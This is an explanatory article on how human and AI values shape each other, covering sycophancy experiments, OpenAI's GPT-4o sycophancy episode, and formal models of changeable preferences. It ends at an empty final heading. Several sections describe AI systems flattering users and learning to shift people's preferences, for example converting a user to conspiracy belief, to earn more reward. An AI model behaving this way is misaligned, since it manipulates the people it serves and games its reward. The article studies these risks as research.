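# Co-evolution of Human and AI Values at Societal Scale

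## What it means for human and AI values to shape each other

Human and AI values co-evolve when human values and AI systems keep changing each other. Developers build chatbots from people's writing and judgments. People then use those chatbots for advice, writing help and company, and some of what the chatbots produce influences how people speak, what they believe and perhaps what they care about. Developers then build the next version from the writing and judgments of people whom the earlier chatbots have already influenced.

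How human and AI values shape each other is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers from that field and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems. Before chatbots, researchers had already studied feedback loops between people and software in recommender systems, which pick the next video or product a person sees. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that personal AI assistants pose a different kind of risk because they generate information and put it in context for their users.

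### One loop, step by step

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of existing writing. After this stage, called pretraining, comes preference training, in which the developer asks people to rate or compare the model's answers and adjusts the model to fit their judgments. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them against a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), raters should have a good education and excellent English, which narrows the pool of people whose judgments shape the model.

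A slight preference among the people who rate a model's outputs may be enough to change its habits. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before preference training and one from after, and had each continue the text. The later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the words the later version used more often they contained. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they found that people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

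That margin is small, and the causal link is plausible but not proven. The two Llama versions also differ in other training steps. For "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, the preference slightly reversed, with participants choosing the version that contained it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word had become conspicuous.

Next, the answers reach users, who pick up some of the habits. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed any pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

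Chatbots can change people's judgment as well as their vocabulary. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with or flattered them at the expense of good advice. On seven-point scales, they were about one point surer than the other half that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern across three experiments with 2,405 participants in a later version, published in *Science* under the same title.

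If a developer trains on those higher ratings, the next model flatters more, which completes the feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues infer this last step from the ratings, but OpenAI has described something similar in a live product. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal for GPT-4o, and later judged that this had probably amplified a shift towards sycophancy.

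AI models also influence later models through the text they add to the web, which is the largest source of training text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Later models are therefore increasingly trained on text that earlier models helped produce. How much of it they are trained on depends on which pages developers select, since the share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

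A later turn of the loop can also reverse an earlier one. Use of "delve", a word ChatGPT overuses, rose in science and technology podcasts to about 44% above its expected level, then fell below that level once it became known as a mark of AI prose. Raters who have grown tired of a word can train a model to avoid it, and Juzek and Ward had suggested in an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), that such public awareness could influence later rounds of RLHF.

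### Values, preferences and beliefs

Words differ greatly from values, though, and the evidence above concerns several different things. A value is a lasting standard of what matters, such as honesty or security. A preference is a ranking of options, such as one answer over another. A belief is a view of what is true.

Most of the papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed take their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats them as a system of abstract motivations behind opinions and actions. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) explain in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that, in this system, power and achievement can conflict with benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, so giving more weight to one value tends to mean giving less to another.

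Values are so abstract that behavior is a poor guide to them. In an example from Tzeng and Dignum, two people both want what is good for the community, but one defends a factory because it brings jobs and the other opposes it because it pollutes the region. People with different values can also act the same way. Asking people what they value doesn't settle the matter either. McKinlay and colleagues discuss an attempt to infer people's values from both their choices and their stated reasons, in which the choices added little to what the reasons showed. They read this as a possible sign that the values people report differ from the ones that drive their choices.

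So a finding about one of the three does not carry over to the others without further evidence. Juzek and Ward's participants revealed a preference about wording, and the podcast data show a habit of speech. Cheng and colleagues measured a belief (that one was in the right) and an intention (to make amends). A participant who concluded that the other person was at fault could lose that intention while valuing reconciliation as much as before. The same caution applies to encouraging results. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short AI dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is a durable change in what people think is true, but they may still care about the same things. To show that a value had changed, a researcher would need to find the same shift across many situations and again much later, which few studies try to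 do.

### The channels in each direction

People shape AI systems through at least five channels. Pretraining text is the broadest, since a model absorbs the vocabulary and assumptions common in its corpus, whether or not the writers had chatbots in mind. Preference training then shifts the model towards what raters like. Personalization and memory adapt the assistant to a single user by storing facts and past conversations and fitting later answers to them.

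The remaining two channels are the developer's behavior documents and product decisions. A behavior document is a written statement of how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI considers agreement with its Model Spec, among other factors, when it defines reward signals, so the document influences the model partly through scoring. Through product decisions, the developer chooses which signals to count and which version to release. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good, and the company relied on the trial and released the update.

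In the other direction, AI influences human values most directly through advice, because someone who asks how to interpret a situation may adopt the interpretation they are given. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of respondents under 30 had used one for relationship advice. Writing help influences people less openly, by suggesting phrases and positions that they then accept as their own. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy issues. Search and summaries determine which facts a reader sees and how those facts are framed. Companionship adds repetition and attachment, since a chatbot that someone confides in every day can give them approval for months.

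The newest way for human and AI values to shape each other is through delegated action. An AI agent that buys, books or replies for someone acts on what it has stored about that person's preferences, and the person then forms new preferences in circumstances the agent helped create. Someone who never has to choose also has fewer occasions to reconsider, and may not discover that their preferences have changed.

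### Fixed-target value learning

Much alignment work sets these influences aside. In fixed-target value learning, developers design an AI to find and serve human values, which they treat as given and unaffected by the AI. Tomašev and colleagues describe RLHF in these terms, as an effort to shrink the gap between people's true preferences and a learned model of them. Whether or not this simplification is a mistake, it lets developers measure progress towards a fixed target.

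In practice, the target can become static at several points, including when ratings are collected. A rating records what someone thought of an answer at that moment, before they had experienced its consequences. OpenAI described this problem with its own update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), writing that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

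A stored user profile can also become outdated. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues built, the assistant's profile of its user moves a set fraction of the way towards the user's current values at each step. Suppose the fraction is 5% and the user's values change abruptly, then stay fixed. The profile needs about 14 steps to cover half the distance to the new values, and during that time the assistant is still serving and recommending the old ones.

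Finally, a behavior document stays the same until someone revises it, but the conduct its words call for can change in the meantime. McKinlay and colleagues give the example of duelling. People still understand honor as a value, but the law in many countries now forbids the duels it once required. A document that says "respect the user's honor" would need a new interpretation each time customs changed.

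Frequently updating a model with new human ratings keeps it from reflecting outdated values, but does not remove the influence of earlier models on those ratings. The people giving new ratings have spent the past year using the previous model, so the more closely a developer tracks current opinion, the more it may be measuring the effects of its own product.

### Value change without AI

AI does not cause every shift in values, either. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart tied people's priorities to the material security of their formative years. As Tomašev and colleagues summarize his work, scarcity favors conformity and security, while stability leaves room for autonomy and self-expression. If priorities form early, a society's values can change even though few adults change their minds, because generations that grew up in comfort gradually replace generations that did not. A survey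 that found rising individualism among today's twenty-year-olds would therefore be weak evidence by itself that chatbots had influenced their values, even if all of them used a chatbot daily.

Word use presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the words that language models overuse were already becoming more common before those models existed, and that raters tend to be young. Part of what looks like machine influence could be a faster version of ordinary generational change.

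Measuring AI's influence requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. For each word in their podcast data, Yakura and colleagues made this estimate from words that had a similar history of use but that ChatGPT does not overuse. They also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had launched then, and found no jump in the words it overuses until the window they examined reached the real launch. No comparison this clean exists for values, which change over decades and are rarely surveyed.

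### Healthy change, lock-in and circular drift

If people and AI systems change each other, the result could still be good. The change is healthy when both keep responding to experience, argument and new circumstances, and people can still reject the results. For example, a person might become more patient after talking through a quarrel with an assistant, and developers might learn from such conversations what good advice looks like.

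Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to revise. Agreement alone is not lock-in. Near-universal opposition to slavery, for example, does not qualify if people hold the view for reasons they could still examine. The worry is a feedback loop that keeps returning people's existing views to them until they no longer see alternatives.

In circular drift, human and AI values keep changing, but only chance and their influence on each other determine the direction. The loop has no external anchor, meaning a source of correction that it neither produces nor alters. To those inside the loop, drift could feel like progress, because each generation would judge the last by standards that the loop had supplied.

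Measuring user satisfaction cannot distinguish these outcomes. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which an assistant and its user stay close to each other, and the user keeps relying on the assistant, while both lose touch with the conditions around them. The user's ratings would be excellent throughout. The outcomes differ in how the pair responds when something outside it changes.

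The discussion of which outcome to expect starts with philosophical argument, because it matters whether a fixed target would be objectionable even if an AI could achieve it. Formal models come next, first of one person, then of lock-in, then of whole populations. They show what follows from their stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can establish cause, though usually only over minutes or days. Records of real conversations, speech and writing cover far more people and time, with much weaker control. Research on culture and institutions includes channels of influence that can't be seen in any single chat log. Company records document what developers changed and the reasons they gave. This bears on how far a few firms can steer social values and what, if anything, could serve as an anchor.

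## Arguments for and against a fixed alignment target

A fixed target could fail simply because developers measured human values badly. The argument from co-evolution goes deeper, since it would apply even if they measured them perfectly. It has four steps:

1. Human values change.
2. AI systems are among the causes of the change.
3. A target that developers measure today will therefore be out of date tomorrow.
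4. A target that they measure tomorrow will partly be the work of their own AI.

People draw two conclusions from this four-step argument. The weaker one, that developers should keep updating the target, is roughly right, though it needs an assumption beyond those four steps. The stronger one, that no target exists apart from the process in which people and AI change each other, doesn't follow.

### Whether values change, and whether AI changes them

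Some apparent changes in values are really changes in belief. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. If Fred learns this and asks for box B, his preference between the boxes has reversed, but he still wants a diamond. An AI that aimed to get Fred a diamond would not need a new target.

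In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that an AI could handle many changes in preferences by serving what people would prefer if they were better informed. They consider this only a partial solution, because preferences also change in ways that new information doesn't explain. Someone may practice an art to come to love it, or get used to having few options, or their preferences may simply drift. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so an AI that aims at informed preferences has no way to choose between them.

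An assistant can also infer that a person's values have changed when they haven't. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation at a manager's request. People often make such compromises and return to their values later. An assistant that updated its picture of the employee after every act would conclude that the employee no longer valued honesty.

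A defender of fixed targets might say that the deepest values hardly change. Americans in 1800 also cared about fairness, and differed from Americans today mainly over whom it covered. But an AI has to act on what people think fairness requires, and that has changed, just as people stopped thinking that honor required duelling.

The claim that AI is among the causes is harder to assess. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, coins the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system influences the values by which people will later judge it. The idea builds on research into predictions that alter what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. He suggests, for example, that people who interact constantly with AI systems may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no measurements,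 and the experiments on word choice and quarrels described earlier did not measure lasting values either.

For the argument to have force, AI's influence on people's values would have to be large, or of a kind that people would object to if they understood it. Being "among the causes" is not enough. Novels and schoolteachers influence values too, and we don't conclude that a survey of adults who went to school measures only their teachers' influence.

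### When a new target is better than an old one

If values do change, partly because of AI, how outdated a target gets depends on how often developers replace it. If a value takes a generation to change and a company releases a new model every few months, the target will never be far behind. The problem is worst for an AI that nobody can revise. Yudkowsky was writing about such a system, a superintelligence, and he wanted to keep humanity from spending eternity wishing the programmers had chosen differently.

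The objection that a fixed target goes out of date assumes that newer values have a better claim to guide the model. Suppose a government spends five years on propaganda that makes its citizens more hostile to foreigners. A model trained before the campaign would be out of date, but many people would not want it updated to match. A change in values is therefore a reason to review the target, but a developer also needs some reason to trust the change before adopting it.

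Some of the changes that AI causes in people's values are better than others. If an assistant explains how a factory farm works and its user stops eating pork, the AI has influenced the user's values, but the user may be glad to have learned the facts. If an assistant flatters a user into thinking that they never need to apologize, the AI has also influenced the user's values, but the change is much harder to defend. Both users end up content with the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied preferences can't be used to distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

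Developers would therefore need a way to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to draw that line. They also consider adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, as if these were different people. Someone would then have to decide how much each self counts. An AI could also raise the total by making the future self easy to please. Researchers have studied this last problem in detail using formal models of influenced preferences.

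### Updating the target or giving it up

Most researchers who write about co-evolution hold some form of the weaker conclusion. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers, most from 2019 to January 2024, and found that alignment research often treats its task as static and one-way. They propose studying how people adapt to AI as well as how AI adapts to people. One challenge they identify for future work is "dynamic co-evolution." On the AI side, it includes updating models continuously from limited data without losing performance. On the human side, it includes better tools for checking AI output and research on how AI changes behavior and social relationships. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025) continue this agenda in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a workshop proposal on how people can "critically engage with and evolve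 alongside" AI systems.

An alignment target can change over time. Shen and colleagues, for example, take human values as the goal of alignment and want AI to keep up as those values develop. Their proposal that developers forecast how values will evolve and prepare models in advance shows how difficult this is. If a widely used assistant starts to act on values that its developer expects people to hold in five years, it may help bring those values about. The forecast will then look accurate whether or not people would have adopted those values on their own.

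Other researchers change what it means to satisfy the target. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) argues that when AI systems interact repeatedly with people, alignment can't be an objective set once during training. The survey describes ProgressGym, a project that uses historical moral data to guide later decisions, and a framework for judging an AI by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole course of events instead of at each answer. Both still need a standard for what counts as progress or satisfaction.

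*Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, a 2022 workshop paper, is about AI systems whose own aims develop during their lifetime, so despite its title it doesn't belong with the stronger conclusion. Since nobody could specify such aims beforehand, the paper proposes that designers build a "meta-function", a higher-level rule that guides the aims until they settle into behavior that fits human values, which are the standard throughout.

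A more radical position defines alignment as the co-evolution of human and AI values. On this view, people and machines both have values that persist because they work well enough in their surroundings, and an AI should learn from precedent, meaning conduct that has lasted. Neither side then has a standard outside this process to match.

Under this definition, no result could count as a failure. If people and AI systems came to agree that cruelty was fine, they would have co-evolved successfully. Survival is also poor evidence of merit, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. And the worry that motivates much of this research makes little sense without a separate standard. McKinlay and colleagues warn that interacting with AI may move people away from their own ideal values, which is possible only if those ideals are something other than the values the interaction produces.

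The four steps don't support the radical position either. A warm thermometer slightly heats the water it measures, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. Values may be less definite than temperatures, especially when a person has changed without learning anything new, but that would show only that the target is vague in places, not that every outcome is equally good. Moral realists, who think that some things are right whatever anyone believes, would reject the stronger conclusion regardless of how measurement affects values.

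Although Großmann thinks that alignment is not well defined, he still needs a target that stays fixed for a while. He imagines an AI that in 2000 invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If Transformers later did great harm, judging the AI by consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect, even though it had done what people wanted at the time. He concludes that people should judge an AI against a target they specified in advance, since otherwise anything that turns out badly could be called misaligned.

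### Fixing the procedure instead of the content

The best defense of a fixed target is that an AI could follow a fixed procedure for finding out what to do, while the content of the target changes as people change. Countries likewise often change their laws while keeping the same procedure for passing them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a modest version, in which an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects should negotiate. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant considers other people's interests, doesn't presume to know what its user values, admits that some choices have no best answer, and lets the user's values grow without manipulating them. In their view, preference training already works somewhat like this, because developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less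 harmful, not which one they would personally enjoy.

This allows a user's values to change without changing the AI's job. But the ideal assistant may let values change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, which leaves open the original question of what is acceptable. Großmann objects similarly to Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but he thinks it moves the problem to defining a fair process. He is right that someone must still choose, but the proposal may be worthwhile because people who disagree about what a law should say can often agree on a procedure for voting on it.

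The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers another defense in *If We Succeed*. He proposes making machines uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential and easier to control. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to work around anyone who objects, while an uncertain one can treat the objection as information about what people want. It can also keep learning if their values change, and nobody has to write down the right values at the start.

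Making an AI uncertain about what people want is a good answer to the claim that targets become outdated, but a weaker one to the claim that the AI helps shape later targets. Suppose half the residents of a town want a new road, and an assistant that slightly favors the road raises support to 60%. If the assistant takes the 60% as evidence of what residents wanted all along, it becomes more confident in a view it helped create. To correct for this, it would need to know how much it had influenced them, and being uncertain about what they want doesn't provide that knowledge.

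### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, the most ambitious of these defenses, was that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Fred's diamond is the simplest case. In a harder one, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would have the AI work out what Fred would want if he became the person he hopes to be, and that person would be horrified by the plan.

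The AI would do this for all of humanity together, including how people would influence one another as they matured. It would act where their extrapolated wishes agree and keep their options open where it couldn't predict what they would decide. The proposal is designed to allow for moral growth. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find practices that seem normal now but will later seem as wrong as slavery. The procedure could even replace itself if people would want that after reflection.

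The result of reflection may depend on where it starts. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. It's hard to say what the hunter-gatherer would want if he "knew more", because learning what the computer scientist knows might make him a different person. Someone could also reach different conclusions after a year of reflection in a monastery than after a year in a law school, and the designers would have to decide which conclusions to use. If people have already spent years taking advice from chatbots, the AI would also be extrapolating from minds that earlier AI had influenced.

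Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might settle at different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His defense was that people with opposed values might choose the same starting point. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake, and asked what they would advise an American atheist building a superintelligence. They couldn't expect him to follow the Quran, but they could tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include everyone in the extrapolation, which is the advice he would give them. This is a good argument for including everyone, but it doesn't settle how far to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky expected neither side to have a strong view on that.

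### A worked example: interracial marriage

Yudkowsky asked how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. He thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have begun to doubt abolition if it led to this. Many states banned such marriages until the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967. The thought experiment can be extended by supposing that Americans had been asking chatbots for advice throughout this period.

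A chatbot with values fixed in 1800 would have advised a mixed couple against marrying, and would later have given their great-great-grandchildren the same advice. With few users, it would have become a curiosity, but if most people had relied on it, it could have delayed the change in attitudes toward such marriages by generations.

A chatbot that followed majority opinion would have supported the right to marry only after most people had come to support it without the chatbot's help. Until then, it would have disagreed with anyone arguing for that right. If its advice also influenced opinion, it would have slowed the shift in majority opinion needed to change its own position.

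A chatbot that aimed at reflective judgment might have supported the interracial couple in 1800, because white Americans who knew more and had spent years living with Black Americans as equals might well have dropped their objections. But the chatbot's developers would have had to decide whose reflection to include. Yudkowsky would include all of humanity, while a developer in 1800 might have counted only white men. Even developers who included everyone might have seen the chatbot approve of interracial marriage and concluded that it was broken. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to accept or reject the outcome, but he saw this danger and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future.

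The example is also biased by hindsight. Most people today approve of the change, but they judge it by standards that the change helped to create. In Germany after 1933, by contrast, a chatbot with values fixed in 1928 could have gone on treating Jews as equal citizens, while one that followed public opinion could have become more hostile to them as the public did. Developers don't know in advance whether a society's values are improving, in which case a fixed target holds it back, or getting worse, in which case a fixed target protects people.

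Argument alone can't settle how much of the change in people's values comes from AI, and so how far developers can trust each new measurement of those values. It also can't settle whether people who start with different values would agree if they all reflected for long enough. Coherent extrapolated volition requires at least some such agreement, as does any use of idealized values to correct the human-AI loop from outside.

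## Models of one person whose preferences the AI can change

A model with one person and one AI assistant is enough to show how training can lead an AI to change the preferences that its developers wanted it to serve. Researchers usually start from a Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices. At each step, the AI takes an action that affects the next state of the world, and a reward function scores the step. The goal is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total score over a set number of steps (the horizon). For a music assistant, the state might be the songs played so far, the action the next song, and the score how much the listener enjoys it.

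In this standard version, the way the listener scores songs never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, and give each θ its own reward function, Rθ. The next θ depends on the current state, the current θ and the AI's action, so the AI can influence how the person will score its later actions.

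A change in θ isn't always a change in values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever current techniques would learn from that person's feedback at the time, so it also reflects moods, mistaken beliefs and lapses of judgment.

### How training can reward influence

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so he scores a step with them −100 and a step without them 10. One exposure turns him into a believer who scores them 100. Suppose the designers have the AI maximize the sum of Bob's scores at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 30, while showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting him gives the highest total over any horizon of three steps or more.

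An AI can learn to change Bob's mind without being told to, because training favors whichever policy earns more reward. This can happen even when the designers think they are maximizing a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems come close to this case, because they maximize clicks over time and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Scoring every step by the person's original preferences would protect Bob, but it can harm other people. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie likes to hear while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If he does change his mind, the chatbot has an incentive to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodic retraining may not end it, because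 a person whose views the AI has kept from changing will sincerely report the same views again.

Designers could instead write a single reward function that takes θ as an input, but they would still have to decide which θ it uses. If it uses the current one, the AI converts Bob. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the AI would again have a single target if designers assumed that people gradually discover one true set of preferences, but that assumption doesn't fit Bob, who learned nothing about himself by being misled.

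### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which are rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Over ten steps, an assistant can play Nora the jazz she likes now, which earns 1 point per step, or 10 in total. Or it can use one step to turn her into a pop fan, which earns no points, and then play pop for nine steps at 2 points each, for a total of 18. Judging by her current tastes, Nora would give the whole second option 0 points.

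The example also assumes that Nora would score jazz 0 if she were a pop fan, that she would keep liking jazz if she had no assistant, and that she would score silence 0 whichever music she liked.

| Rule | Whose scores count | What the assistant plays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Nora's at each step, as she is then | Pop (18 against 10) | Rewards making people easier to please |
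| Final reward | Nora's at the end, applied to every step | Pop (18 against 10) | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Nora's at the start, applied to every step | Jazz (10 against 0) | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Nora would have had without the AI | Jazz (10 against 0) | Gives the AI no credit for improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Nora's at each step, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Jazz (pop is forbidden) | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
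| Myopic reward | Nora's now, ignoring later steps | Jazz (1 against 0) | Misses long-term costs and benefits |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Nora the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Nora she could become | Either | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward would favor converting Nora even if she hated it while it was happening. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to this rule because raters judge an answer after reading it, which lets the model earn higher ratings by flattering or persuading them. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF under myopic reward.

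Three of the rules that leave Nora alone (initial, natural shifts and myopic reward) do worse in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. Under any of these rules, the AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though once he is a poet, he rates every step −10.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as having no AI. It then rules out any passing policy if another is better for one version and no worse for the rest. In Nora's case, jazz and pop both pass because neither version of her scores either below silence. If the present Nora gave the conversion −1, only jazz would pass. If Nora the pop fan also disliked jazz, the assistant could only stay silent.

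Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail in a real product. A spelling tutor could probably use privileged reward safely, since nearly everyone agrees on what counts as success.

In a second example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike, though many people would want the AI to urge Diana and leave Bob alone. The scores don't include how each of them came to change, which seems to be what matters.

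### Incentives that designers may not see

The assistant gains by converting Nora only if it plans at least three steps ahead, since jazz and pop both earn 2 points over two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's average score after the change would exceed the best average without it, making the change earns more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

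A shorter horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people, but it can create others. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Designers can also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a behavior would improve a system's performance but the learning method doesn't lead the system to adopt it. Changing the learning method can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

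Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. A learner that considers only the current step should never cooperate, and with a basic learning method it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, partly because those gaining points from earlier cooperation were more likely to be copied.

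In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues' simulation assumed that seeing an article always raised interest in its topic, so the finding is only that the training method increased the change. The increase appeared only in learners that predicted more than about 60% of clicks correctly. They tried to prevent it by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. The rotation largely worked in the game but failed in the recommender.

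A company could unintentionally produce a similar effect in chatbots, which Krueger and colleagues did not study. It might train a chatbot to give good single answers and then keep whichever version retained the most users. Choosing versions this way could favor long-term influence on users, even if no training step rewarded it.

### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran ask whose scores count and also limit how an AI may change preferences. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Someone might want to skip today's run, plan to finish a marathon, think of herself as an athlete and value achievement. If she skipped the run, an AI that learned only from what she did today might help her skip more.

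They treat alignment as a control problem, in which the AI influences the path a person's preferences take over time. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being along the whole path, subject to five conditions:

- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: when the person looks back at the end, their dissatisfaction with the path stays below a limit.
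- Epistemic integrity: errors in the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences are not expected to grow.
- Bounded influence: the gap between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under some baseline stays below a cap at every step, and the sum of the gaps stays within a budget.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

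These conditions would not necessarily protect Nora. As a contented pop fan she would endorse her conversion, and the assistant could have converted her without telling her anything false. Bounded influence might stop it. If the gap between liking jazz and liking pop is 1, converting her at the first step adds 1 for each of the nine remaining steps, for a total of 9. A budget of 5 would forbid this but would allow the same conversion at the fifth step, when only five steps remain.

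The budget also penalizes good changes more the longer they last. If an assistant helps someone quit smoking for good, the gap counts again every day, and the total eventually exceeds any fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change as well, but their formula limits the size of the gap, however long it took to develop. Counting only the new change at each step would fix both problems.

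Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave others to choose the limits, the distance measure and the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational AI. They also accept that using no intervention as the baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

### Measuring a change in preferences

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest of the five conditions to test, because researchers can ask people for forecasts and check them against events. Inner coherence is harder to interpret. For example, a smoker who wants to quit has conflicting preferences, and an AI could end the conflict by helping him quit or by talking him out of wanting to.

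Researchers could test bounded influence by comparing an assistant's users with people who go without it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. A similar trial could estimate an assistant's average effect on its users, but not what any one of them would otherwise have preferred. People without the assistant would still live among its users, so the comparison might understate its influence.

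Asking people what they want isn't fully reliable, because their answers can depend on the wording and change over time. They favor a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its survival rate instead of its death rate, though the odds are the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when someone's moral judgments change, whether a developer should follow the new ones depends on why they changed. The person may have formed a better view, or may have stopped weighing all the information.

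### Can an AI change how people want to change?

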